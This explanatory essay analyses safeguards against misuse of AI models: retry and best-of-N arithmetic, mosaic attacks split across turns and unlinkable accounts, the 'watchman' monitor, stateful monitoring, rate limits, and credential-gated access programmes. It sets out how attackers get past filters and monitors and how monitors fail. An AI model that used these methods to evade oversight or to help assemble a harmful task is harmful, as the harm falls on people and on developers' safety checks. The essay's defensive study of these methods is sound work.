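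For some models, this improvement added little or no harm. The share of useful information that GPT-5-mini gave rose from 37.6 to 72.1 per cent, while its average harm score rose from 1.5 to 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose from 20.2 to 45.9 per cent, and its harm score stayed at 1.5. Much of what these models had withheld was apparently like the information in states A and B, which the AI could safely give to everyone. For other models, harm increased along with usefulness. Qwen3-Next-80B's share rose from 30.6 to 70.7 per cent, but its harm score rose from 1.5 to 2.3.

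The models also became more helpful when users explained their purpose later in the conversation. Harm scores rose too, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. Part of this increase is automatic, because each conversation is scored by its most harmful reply, and longer conversations contain more replies. Models that began with a firm refusal did not stay safer than the others.

Attackers can copy these explanations, so a model has no reason to wait for one before giving details that are safe for anyone to have. It could include those details in its first reply, and honest users would not have to explain themselves.

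## Repeated attempts, split requests and new accounts

The filter examples so far gave each attacker one attempt, so a filter that blocked 90 per cent of attempts also stopped 90 per cent of attackers. But attackers can try again after a refusal, or split a harmful task into requests that look harmless and send them from different accounts. A model that allows each attacker only one request therefore understates leakage.

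### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose the model blocks each attempt with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An attacker who makes k attempts fails every time with probability 0.9^k, so his chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^k.

With twenty attempts, this is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

In the invented example, the filter's 5 per cent setting refused 49 honest users and let two of the 20 attackers through, for a loss of 249. If each attacker makes six independent attempts and honest users give up after one refusal, about 9.4 attackers get an answer and the loss is 986, slightly more than the 980 from refusing everyone. With twenty attempts, about 17.6 attackers succeed and the loss is 1,806. To keep an attacker's chance of success at 10 per cent over twenty attempts, the filter would have to block 99.5 per cent of attempts, but even the setting that refuses 40 per cent of honest users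 blocks only 99 per cent.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked request. Requests can also differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of harmful requests get through 19 per cent of the time and the other half 1 per cent of the time, for an average of 10 per cent. An attacker who makes twenty attempts at one request succeeds 99 per cent of the time if the request is easy and 18 per cent if it is hard. The average is 58 per cent, while the formula gives 88 per cent if every request has a 10 per cent chance.

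*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern in data on jailbreaks and mathematics problems. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many prompts, it can fall much more slowly, as a power law, because some prompts have a very low chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore distinguishes an attacker who keeps trying one harmful request from one who picks a new request at random each time. In the illustration, the attacker who switches would succeed 88 per cent of the time, if any harmful answer would satisfy him.

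An attacker may also learn from each refusal, in which case his attempts are not independent. His later attempts are then more likely to succeed than his first, and the formula underestimates leakage.

Retries are especially damaging to a policy that answers a random share of requests. In an earlier illustration, refusing nine requests in ten deterred attackers because an attempt cost 3 and had an expected gain of 3. If an attacker can resend the request at no extra cost, twenty tries have an expected gain of about 26 and a total cost of 3. The developer could prevent this by making one random draw per user and keeping the result, but a user who opened a new account would get a new draw.

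### Requests that are harmful only in combination

Suppose that a harmful result requires three pieces of information, and that people often want each piece for harmless reasons. If an attacker asks for them one at a time, a model that considers each request separately will supply all three. La Malfa and colleagues call this a mosaic attack in *Reflections and Fragments*. Their game lasts for a fixed number of turns, and they assess harm over the whole conversation, so a conversation can be harmful even if every reply in it would be harmless alone.

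Only some harmful aims can be split up in this way. When the researchers used language models to check about 40,000 malicious objectives from WildJailbreak, they found that 38.8 per cent could be divided into parts that together preserved the original intent.

The first theorem concerns an "ambiguous fragment", a prompt that can occur at the same turn of an honest user's conversation and an attacker's. An answer is useful to the honest user but completes the attacker's harm, while a refusal prevents the harm but makes the honest user's conversation worthless. For example, C is ambiguous if some honest users want only C and some attackers already have A and B.

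According to Theorem 4.1, if such a prompt exists, a policy that sees only the current prompt cannot both prevent all harm and be of any use in the honest conversation. Such a policy must answer the prompt with the same probability, p, in both conversations. An attacker chooses the prompts, so he can always bring about his version of the conversation and succeed with probability at least p. Preventing all harm therefore requires p = 0, which means refusing the honest user every time.

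The conflict is this sharp only because the theorem allows no leakage. A developer who accepts some leakage can use the break-even rule again and answer C if few enough of the people who send it already have A and B.

Giving the policy a few more prompts doesn't necessarily help. La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations of N prompts that differ only in the first prompt, which determines whether the last answer is harmful. If the policy's input includes fewer than N of the most recent prompts, it is the same for both conversations at the last turn, so the same argument applies. Any fixed window therefore fails on some longer conversation. In the theorem, the policy's input can include earlier prompts but not the model's earlier replies, which the model could use to pass information forward.

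### The watchman

As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose a "watchman", a running record that the system updates at every turn. The policy takes the record and the current prompt as input. The record can leave out most of the conversation, but it has to show whether answering now would be unsafe, meaning that the answer could lead to harm even if the model refuses every later prompt.

The policy refuses when an answer would be unsafe and otherwise gives one. Theorem 5.1 proves that it prevents all harm and still gives honest users some help, under four conditions:

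- The record never treats a conversation in which an answer would be unsafe the same as one in which it would be safe.
- Whenever an honest user needs an answer, giving it is safe.
- Refusing at every turn never causes harm.
- If the record treats several honest users alike and they send the same prompt, a single answer can help them all.

The policy is safe in any conversation. If the model answered at least once, it gave its last answer only because doing so was safe, and it refused everything afterwards, so by the definition of a safe answer the conversation cannot have ended in harm. If the model never answered, the third condition rules out harm.

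The second condition is the hardest to meet. A security engineer may need A, B and C to test his own system, and his conversation may be identical to an attacker's. The watchman policy would then refuse him the last piece, because answering could be harmful. The theorem excludes such entirely dual-use conversations by assumption. Memory therefore helps only when earlier prompts distinguish honest users from attackers.

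If a harm takes m pieces to complete, an exact watchman may also have to distinguish all 2^m combinations of pieces that the user has already requested. With 20 pieces, that is more than a million states, but recording the current state takes only 20 bits, one for each piece, so memory is not an obstacle.

Working out whether a new request completes a harm can be harder. If the system has stored N items and can test only one combination at a time, with no pattern to guide it, it may have to test all 2^N combinations. A randomized algorithm that is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time still needs at least a third of that many tests. But if extra information never makes a harmful combination harmless, the system can test everything together in a single query. That assumption seems reasonable for many kinds of technical knowledge.

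### How the watchman's errors affect users

A real monitor will make mistakes. If it misses an unsafe answer with probability at most δ_FN, and wrongly blocks an answer that an honest user needs with probability at most δ_FP, then over N turns

probability of harm ≤ N × δ_FN,
help given ≥ (1 − δ_FP) × the help an exact watchman would allow.

With a 1 per cent miss rate and twenty turns, the probability of harm is at most 20 per cent. With a 5 per cent rate of wrongful blocks, honest users keep at least 95 per cent of the help, however long the conversation. But this second result assumes that the value of each answer adds to the total. If the errors are independent, an honest user who needs all twenty answers to finish a task gets them only 36 per cent of the time.

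Both rates are worst cases over all possible conversations, so a developer cannot estimate them from average accuracy on a test set. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same conversation and misses one unsafe answer, its worst-case miss rate is 1, because an attacker can use that conversation every time. La Malfa and colleagues show that a monitor can be easy to learn from labelled examples and still make rare errors that an attacker can exploit.

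They also tested their self-play models on WildMosaic, a dataset they assembled for split requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on prompts held out from training. In each test, a trained model faced an untrained opponent.

| Model | Neither side trained | Attacker trained | Defender trained | Benign prompts refused, before → after defender training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
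| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 0 → 0.3 |
| Gemma4-26B | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 0 → 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0 → 5.0 |

Defensive training reduced leakage in all three models, but false refusals rose very slightly for Qwen and more for the others. None of them came close to preventing all harm, and almost half of the attacks on Gemma still succeeded. The improvement was also uneven across subjects. On AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, the success rate of drug-related attacks on Qwen rose from 6 per cent to 18 per cent after training.

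These results do not test the watchman theorem, because the researchers did not build a watchman. The attacks last three turns, which is too short to show whether a model can keep track of what matters over a long conversation.

### Accounts that the service cannot link

La Malfa and colleagues treat several coordinated attackers as one player, whose combined history the defender can see. An attacker with several accounts may be able to hide that history. If A, B and C are unsafe only in combination and a different account asks for each, a monitor that sees only one account will find nothing unsafe.

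*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service can do in this situation. Its ideal defender has unlimited computing power, sees every request ever sent, knows exactly which accounts the service can link, and can tell which piece of a harmful task each answer would provide. The only thing the defender doesn't know is who combines the answers outside the service.

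A service that cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person cannot identify attackers. Three unlinked accounts might belong to one attacker or to three strangers, and the service could receive exactly the same requests in either case. A better classifier would not help, because those requests are its only input.

Sun and colleagues first consider an attacker who makes one request for each piece of a task. Suppose there are three pieces, and 10, 20 and 40 honest users also request the first, second and third. The defender can stop the attack while blocking the fewest honest users by refusing all 11 requests for the first piece, which wrongly blocks 10 people. If it does this half the time, it blocks five honest users on average and the attack succeeds half the time. It can't do better, because each of the 11 requests is equally likely to be the attacker's.

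With several tasks, let D be the sum of these smallest numbers. If the defender can block B honest requests on average, the lowest possible attack success rate is

S(B) = max(0, 1 − B/D).

In the paper's data, 11,393 honest requests match pieces of 91 harmful tasks. The defender would have to block D = 1,998 of these requests, or 17.54 per cent, to stop every attack. If it could block only 1 per cent, attacks would still succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

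The formula assumes that accounts give no clue to who is an attacker. If honest requests for a piece keep coming from the same familiar accounts and attackers use new ones, the defender can stop every attack by blocking new accounts, which blocks only 0.80 per cent of the matching honest requests. Sun and colleagues also tried random groupings between these extremes. At a limit of 1 per cent, attacks against a rule that blocks newcomers had a median success rate of 80 per cent, with most groupings between 36 and 91 per cent. The false refusals under such a rule fall on honest newcomers.

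### Why retries remove the good options

Retries make even the favourable grouping much less useful. Let R be the number of attempts allowed at each piece, β the share of honest requests that the defender blocks, and d the share it would have to block to stop every attack when R is 1. If honest users also retry after a refusal, the lowest possible attack success rate is

S_R(β) = max(0, 1 − β/(d[R − (R − 1)β])).

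In the favourable case, where d is 0.80 per cent, a defender limited to blocking 1 per cent of honest requests can stop every one-attempt attack. With two attempts, 37 per cent of attacks succeed, and with sixteen, 92 per cent do.

Part of this increase comes from counting requests rather than people. To stop a persistent attacker, the defender must block every attempt at a piece, including every attempt by the honest users who want it. As R grows, those users have more requests blocked, but no more users go without an answer. Sun and colleagues show that if the developer counts only honest users who never get an answer, the best attack success rate no longer depends on R.

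Learning from refusals is a more serious problem. Suppose an attacker can present each request in several ways, and the best presentation of piece i gets through with probability r_i. Once he has found the best presentations, his chance of obtaining every piece within R independent attempts each is

(1 − (1 − r_1)^R) × (1 − (1 − r_2)^R) × …

If there are three pieces and each r_i is 0.5, the attacker succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time with one attempt per piece and 91 per cent with five. The defender can keep this chance from approaching 1 as attempts increase only if it refuses at least one of the pieces every time it is requested. If honest users' requests for that piece look the same as the attacker's, the defender must refuse all of those too.

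The attacker also learns more than the defender, because he can see from each response whether that way of presenting the request worked, while the defender can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or an honest user.

### The test on 91 tasks

To test these ideas, Sun and colleagues created 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model could not complete it alone, and a commercial model's answers to separate, permissible requests could be combined to complete it. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten matching honest requests. The researchers ran the code to check that each honest request produced the same function as the attacker's request.

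The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence. A policy could block at most 1 per cent of matching honest requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. They chose each policy's settings on separate tasks, then tested it on tasks from both familiar and new families. The table gives results, in per cent, for one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded, familiar kinds | Matching honest requests blocked | Attacks that succeeded, new families | Matching honest requests blocked |
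|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier based on wording | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge of accumulated requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Judge given descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Perfect knowledge of pieces, one record for all users | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

The other four policies let at least 99 per cent of attacks succeed on both sets. No policy that stayed within the limits made attacks much less successful. The policy with perfect knowledge of the pieces stopped every attack, but by treating all users as if they might be working together. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no matching honest requests, but attackers with new accounts always succeeded.

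In a separate test designed to be easier for the defence, the classifier based on wording let only 8.75 per cent of attacks succeed on the first attempt. After one retry, 98.75 per cent had succeeded. If the retry had been independent of the first attempt, with the same chance of success, the figure would have been about 17 per cent. The retry could use a different wording and account, so a block on the first attempt did little to predict whether the second would be blocked.

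Sun and colleagues also simulated an attacker who used Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which of several options works best. The attacker saw only whether the service allowed or blocked his own requests. Across 3,072 simulated settings, his median success rate was 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for an attacker who always used the same approach. An attacker who knew each approach's true chance of success reached 99.8 per cent. The defence stayed fixed during these simulations, but a real developer might update it as the attacker learned.

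The test probably understates what a service could achieve against less careful attackers. To make scoring practical, the researchers used a small 2-billion-parameter model as the judge in four policies. They also rotated which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that the wording could not identify him. Rotating the requests is right for testing an attacker who imitates honest users perfectly, but there are no public data on how often real attackers do so, or on how many honest users ask for the same pieces.

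### Linking accounts by what they ask

A service can sometimes link accounts by comparing their requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most relevant excerpts together and decides whether to block the current request.

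The researchers mixed split-up cyberattacks with ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8 per cent of attack campaigns and wrongly refused a request in 1.47 per cent of benign conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55 per cent at the same rate of wrongful refusals. The advantage was larger with ten benign conversations for every harmful one. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, so some attackers may have obtained useful answers before being blocked.

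Sun and colleagues adapted this design for their own test, where it blocked almost nothing. This may be partly because the small judge gave nearly every request the same score. The two tests also used different honest traffic. In the test by Brown and colleagues, most benign users were doing something unlike the attack, so similar requests were evidence of a campaign. Sun and colleagues included many honest users who wanted exactly the same pieces as the attacker, so similarity was weak evidence that users were working together. Linking requests by content is therefore likely to work best for unusual tasks and worst for the common dual-use requests that cause most of the difficulty.

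Even 1.47 per cent is a high rate of false refusals for a large service. It amounts to 14,700 conversations per million, and most real traffic probably contains far more than 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers have a much lower rate of 0.05 per cent, although it is measured per query, not per conversation.

Linking requests also reduces privacy. The service has to keep requests from many users and compare them, and a model may read excerpts from one person's conversations to decide whether to answer another. An honest user can be refused because of what strangers have asked, and cannot correct the mistake without knowing about those requests. Links based on timing or network connections can cause similar mistakes, since colleagues or students may share a connection. People who use separate accounts to keep their work and private lives apart would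 lose some of that separation.

### Delayed checks and rate limits

Some evidence appears only after the model has answered. Brown and colleagues cite an operation in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets and divided the work into small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic discovered the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Such an investigation can end a campaign, but attackers keep the answers they already have.

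The service could instead hold back sensitive answers until it has checked them. This helps if the delay produces new evidence, such as confirmation from the owner of a system. Waiting for more requests from unlinked accounts may not help, because those requests don't show who is combining the answers. The delay also harms honest users with urgent problems, such as an engineer responding to a break-in.

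Rate limits reduce the number of attempts only if attackers can't easily open new accounts. An attacker with ten accounts limited to two attempts each still gets twenty attempts. A limit is more effective when each account costs something. Suppose an answer is worth 30 to an attacker and the filter has an independent 90 per cent chance of blocking each attempt. Two attempts give him a 19 per cent chance of success, worth 5.7, so an account that costs 6 would deter him. If each account allowed twenty attempts, it would have to cost more than 26. An attacker who learned from one account how to succeed with the next would be harder to deter.

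Honest users would have to pay for accounts too. If each answer is worth 1 to them and the model refuses 5 per cent of their requests, an account that costs 6 is worthwhile only for someone with at least seven questions. The cost matters little to a company that asks thousands, but it excludes a person who needs only one answer. A strict limit on attempts is instead hardest on people who ask many legitimate questions, including security teams whose automated agents send requests all day.

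## Replacing claims with verified identity

An account fee is the same for everyone, so it can turn away a person with one honest question while an attacker is willing to pay it. A credential, meaning proof of identity or authorisation from outside the conversation, can be much easier for honest users to provide than for attackers. A security engineer may only have to log in through her employer, while an attacker would have to get a job there, bribe someone or steal an account.

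### When a costly signal is believable

Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a difference in cost can make a signal informative. In his best-known example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't affect productivity, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so that qualifying raises the wage by 1. Less productive workers won't get y* units of education if y* is more than 1, and more productive workers will if y* is less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore gives a separating equilibrium.

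Similar reasoning applies to a credential. Let an honest user gain g_h from access to the model's answers and pay c_h, in money, time and effort, for the credential. Let g_a and c_a be the same figures for an attacker. If the model answers only holders, honest users get the credential and attackers do not when

c_h < g_h and c_a > g_a.

A credential check has to deter attackers without deterring honest users, and being harder for attackers isn't enough to ensure that. Suppose access is worth 10 to an honest user and 30 to an attacker. If the burden of passing the check is 2 for the honest user and 20 for the attacker, the check fails because the attacker still gains 10. Burdens of 2 and 40 keep out only the attacker, while burdens of 12 and 40 keep out both. The developer therefore wants the easiest check that attackers find not worth passing, since anything harder only adds to the burden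 on honest users.

In Spence's model, workers choose their education, and employers then respond to it. A developer instead announces its requirement before anyone applies, which economists call screening. The developer can pick the least burdensome requirement that works, whereas Spence's workers may have to meet a higher one because employers have come to expect it.

### What a credential saves in the example

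Honest users and attackers vary in what they gain and in the money or effort a credential takes, so a real credential only partly separates them. Suppose that 70 per cent of the honest users and 5 per cent of the attackers in the invented example obtain one. The model answers 686 honest users and refuses 294. One of the 20 attackers gets an answer and does 100 in harm. The total loss is 394, compared with 980 for refusing everyone and 2,000 for answering everyone. Attackers are now one in 687 of the people the model answers, well below the break-even share of one in 101.

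Answering holders remains worthwhile as long as the attackers among them do less harm than the 686 that honest holders gain. Six attackers would do harm of 600 and seven would do 700, so the policy fails once about a third of attackers hold the credential. In general, if a share r of honest users and a share s of attackers hold it, the developer should answer holders when

s/r < (1 − p)v/(pH),

which is 0.49 in the example. A lie detector had to meet the same condition. The credential can fail it because too many attackers get in or because too few honest users do. If only 10 per cent of honest users held it, answering those 98 people would not make up for a single attacker.

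These figures leave out what people spend on getting the credential. If each of the 686 honest holders lost 0.2 this way, the total loss would rise to 531.

A credential can also make a filter more useful, because the developer can use different settings for holders and non-holders. The table gives the lowest loss available in the example, assuming the filter works equally well on both groups.

| Policy | Attackers do not reword | Attackers can remove up to 30 points |
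|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 249 | 792 |
| Credential alone | 394 | 394 |
| Both | 160 | 391 |

When attackers don't reword their requests, the developer does best with the 5 per cent setting for credential holders and the stricter 20 per cent setting for everyone else, since attackers make up 6 per cent of the people without a credential. If attackers do reword them, the filter adds almost nothing, so the developer should refuse everyone without a credential and use the most lenient threshold for holders.

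### What a credential has to predict

In *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a useful credential must be hard for attackers to copy and must help predict how people will use the answers. A passport is hard to forge, but if attackers own passports as often as honest users do, s equals r and the developer learns nothing about what the holder intends.

Even a credential that meets both requirements may leave attackers with some minimum amount of help, and Wu and colleagues identify a stronger condition that removes it. The simple model of a perfect imitator suggests what this condition involves. If the imitator obtains the credential with probability s, and the AI answers a share q of honest holders and nobody without the credential, he gets an answer with probability at least sq. As long as the AI answers some honest holders, this minimum is zero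 only if s is zero, which requires that no attacker hold a credential that unlocks the answer. If s is 5 per cent and q is 1, the minimum falls from 100 to 5 per cent. This is an average over attackers, and one who has the credential still gets an answer every time.

No identity check can guarantee that s is zero, because an issuer cannot look up a person's purpose. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) draws a related distinction for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. A system can confirm afterwards whether an agent kept to its budget, but it can only estimate whether the agent did what the user wanted. The paper therefore objects to the phrase "verified intent" and proposes that systems report a clear pass or fail for rules and a separate, openly uncertain score for intent. Similarly, a developer that checks credentials can verify that someone works at a hospital, but has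 to estimate what that person will do with an answer about viruses.

### Checking the answer's subject and the user's credentials

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes asking users for credentials only when an answer falls into a risky category. A developer that demanded them for every question would lose most of its honest users. The developer defines the risky categories, such as advanced virology. A classifier decides whether the answer the model is writing belongs to one of them, and if it does, the system checks whether the user has the verification required for that category. The system refuses clearly harmful requests no matter who sends them.

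Wybitul suggests starting with two levels. General programming and everyday questions would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from an authorised representative of the institution. Outside companies that already verify identities would carry out the checks. The developer would publish the requirements so people could get a credential before they needed it.

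The system's response would also depend on the classifier's confidence. If the classifier confidently placed an answer in a risky category, an unverified user would get a refusal that named the missing verification. In a borderline case, the model would continue and the system would keep more detailed logs for later review. This would spare honest users some false refusals, but an attacker who kept requests near the border would get answers before anyone reviewed them.

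For the classifier, Wybitul considers both filters like those developers already use and a new design inside the model. Filters have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and an attacker may get an answer past them because they fail to interpret it. The new design uses gradient routing, a training technique that confines what a model learns from chosen examples to a chosen part of the network. A small "expert module" would learn from the virology examples, and a gate would learn to switch it on whenever the model needed that knowledge. Each time the module was switched on, the system would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they were missing.

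Wybitul did not test the access rules or the gated modules. Gradient routing has shown promise in smaller models, but the paper says it still needs to be tested in large ones. The design depends on the module holding knowledge that the rest of the model lacks. If the main network could answer a virology question without the module, the gate might stay closed and nobody would check the user. The developer also has to choose the categories before training, so it could not easily add one for a danger it discovered later.

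The paper argues that access controls would stop unverified users from splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. This works only if at least one necessary piece falls into a restricted category, as a question about viral surface proteins does in Wybitul's example. An attacker could still get around the controls if every piece looked like ordinary programming.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

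OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI later added further levels of access for people willing to do more to prove that they defend computer systems. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they want to support. OpenAI says approval is not automatic and that it also considers how far an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity community. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application form for companies, OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

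In August, OpenAI divided access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models with special cybersecurity training, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both tiers are open to approved individuals and organisations doing authorised work. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, restricts what they may do and requires legal declarations. Since 1 September, it has also required individual accounts to use hardware security keys, which are physical devices needed to log in.

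OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced cybersecurity requests, such as building a chain of exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A credential that only switched off the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a different model before approved users could benefit. That model completes nearly everything in the test, so leakage at this tier depends mostly on who is given access and on what the monitoring catches.

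OpenAI restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra more tightly. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rates the model as Critical for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue members would get access later. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government and companies from the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

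For everyone else, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including for defenders. It also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This risk rating is the reverse of a credential, since it singles out people the developer distrusts. If the rating depends mainly on an account's past behaviour, an attacker can escape it by opening a new account, but can't get a credential that way.

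### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic gives the credential a larger role. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but that its safeguards send requests for exploits or penetration testing to the company's less capable Opus models. The safeguards also send Opus questions about research and development in the life sciences.

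Anthropic uses a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program to decide who can use Mythos 5.1 with more permissive safeguards for their field. At launch, the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and the cyber programme did not yet cover it. Anthropic worked with the US government to set up the life sciences programme and enrol its first participants.

The cyber programme had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers covering Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models. Only paying customers can apply. They provide details of their organisation and the person applying, describe their security work, and declare that they have the security controls their tier requires. Independent researchers can apply, but Anthropic offers individuals only the Defense tier. By late November the newest model in the programmes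 was Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic also gives all customers on enterprise plans indirect access to Mythos through Claude Security, a product that runs on the model. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, which a person then reviews. This restricts the task instead of the user, so an attacker with access to the product would gain less than one who could ask the model anything.

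The announcements of Daybreak and Mythos 5.1 do not give the share of honest applicants who gain access (r) or the share of attackers who do (s). Whether a credential is worth having depends on these two numbers. A developer can estimate r from its application records, but it learns about s only from the attackers it catches.

### Honest users who cannot get a credential

Most of the remaining loss in the example falls on the 294 honest users without the credential. In practice they would include students, freelancers, volunteers who maintain free software, and researchers in countries the programmes do not cover. Government decisions can also exclude people. Export controls interrupted access to the earlier Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

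Checks can also give inconsistent results. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic's programme verified him instantly. When he applied to OpenAI as an individual, he passed the identity check but still could not get access, and support staff told him they had no way to escalate the problem. This is one person's account and he suspects a software fault, but such a fault denies an honest user the same answers as a rule that excludes him.

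A developer can reduce this loss by accepting weaker evidence. Suppose an easier check raised the share of honest users with the credential from 70 to 90 per cent and the share of attackers from 5 to 10 per cent. The developer would answer 196 more honest users and one more attacker, and the loss would fall from 394 to 298. With H/v at 100, easing the check reduces the loss whenever it lets in more than 100 honest users per additional attacker.

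Unverified users also lose less if a weaker model answers them instead of their being refused. If its answers were worth half as much to the 294 honest users and did not help attackers, the loss would fall from 394 to 247. A more precise filter also helps unverified users. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards intervene about 60 per cent less often per session in Claude Code than Fable 5's earlier ones did. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that improve the security of open-source software. The credits pay for usage, but a volunteer without a recognised organisation may still have trouble getting approval.

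### Privacy

An identity check attaches a name to questions that people may have good reasons to keep private. A company looking for flaws in its own products, for example, would not want a record of those flaws to leak. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is introducing a system for enterprise customers that keeps this data on the customer's own infrastructure. Automated monitoring still runs there, and by default the customer does any human review. This protects the customer's secrets, but it can leave an employer to investigate its own staff.

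Another solution is an anonymous credential, which uses cryptography to let a person prove that an issuer has approved him without revealing who he is. *Differential Trust* (2026) designs such a system, in which credentials can carry different weights. It warns that malicious users could exploit the anonymity to collect many credentials and coordinate without leaving a trace, so issuers must strictly limit how many they hand out in each period. Anonymity would also make misuse harder to punish, and a developer that could not link a holder's requests could not notice that together they made up an attack.

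### Stolen credentials and insiders

An attacker can get past the strictest application process by taking over the account of someone who has already passed it. In the example, he would have 686 honest holders to choose from. If six more attackers broke into holders' accounts, the seven attackers would do harm of 700, and the developer would do better to refuse everyone. Attackers would need to take over fewer than one account in 100 to cause this, which is a good reason to require hardware security keys.

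Attackers may also build up false credentials instead of stealing real ones. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a common system for verifying people, companies and machines before they use powerful capabilities. It acknowledges that people could learn which confirmations unlock which capabilities and then manufacture weak ones cheaply. Its defences include grading the sources of confirmations, checking that confirmations are independent of each other, and letting old ones expire. Stricter settings make the system harder to cheat but more expensive for honest applicants, and whoever runs the system chooses the settings.

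Insiders are harder to screen out because they hold genuine credentials. An employee who turns to crime already has a credential for legitimate work and needs nothing extra to use it in an attack, so c_a is effectively zero. Punishment may still deter him, since the developer knows who he is. If an attack is worth 30 to him and he would lose a career worth 200 if caught, he will refrain if he thinks the chance of detection is above 15 per cent. The credential then deters him by making him accountable, which requires someone to monitor what he does.

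A credential also does not show that its holder is authorised to do a particular job. A real penetration tester may ask for help with a system that no client has hired him to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two September models reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Vetting makes such claims more believable on average, but a dishonest credential holder can make them as easily as an honest one.

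Credential holders can also share answers. If the one attacker with a credential in the example shared his answer with the other 19, leakage would rise to 2,000 and the total loss to 2,294. That is worse than answering everyone, because the developer would still be refusing 294 honest users. Monitoring can reveal a holder who asks an unusual number of questions for other people, but someone sharing one useful answer needs to ask only once.

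### Who gains from the gate

Companies with access to the strongest models can find and fix flaws before their competitors do. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and that Anthropic had by then given access to more than 200 companies and governments. A large firm can afford to lobby and can more easily show that it would strengthen the wider security community, which is one of OpenAI's criteria. The developers also have an interest in who gets access, since they sell to the companies they approve. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical revenue stream.

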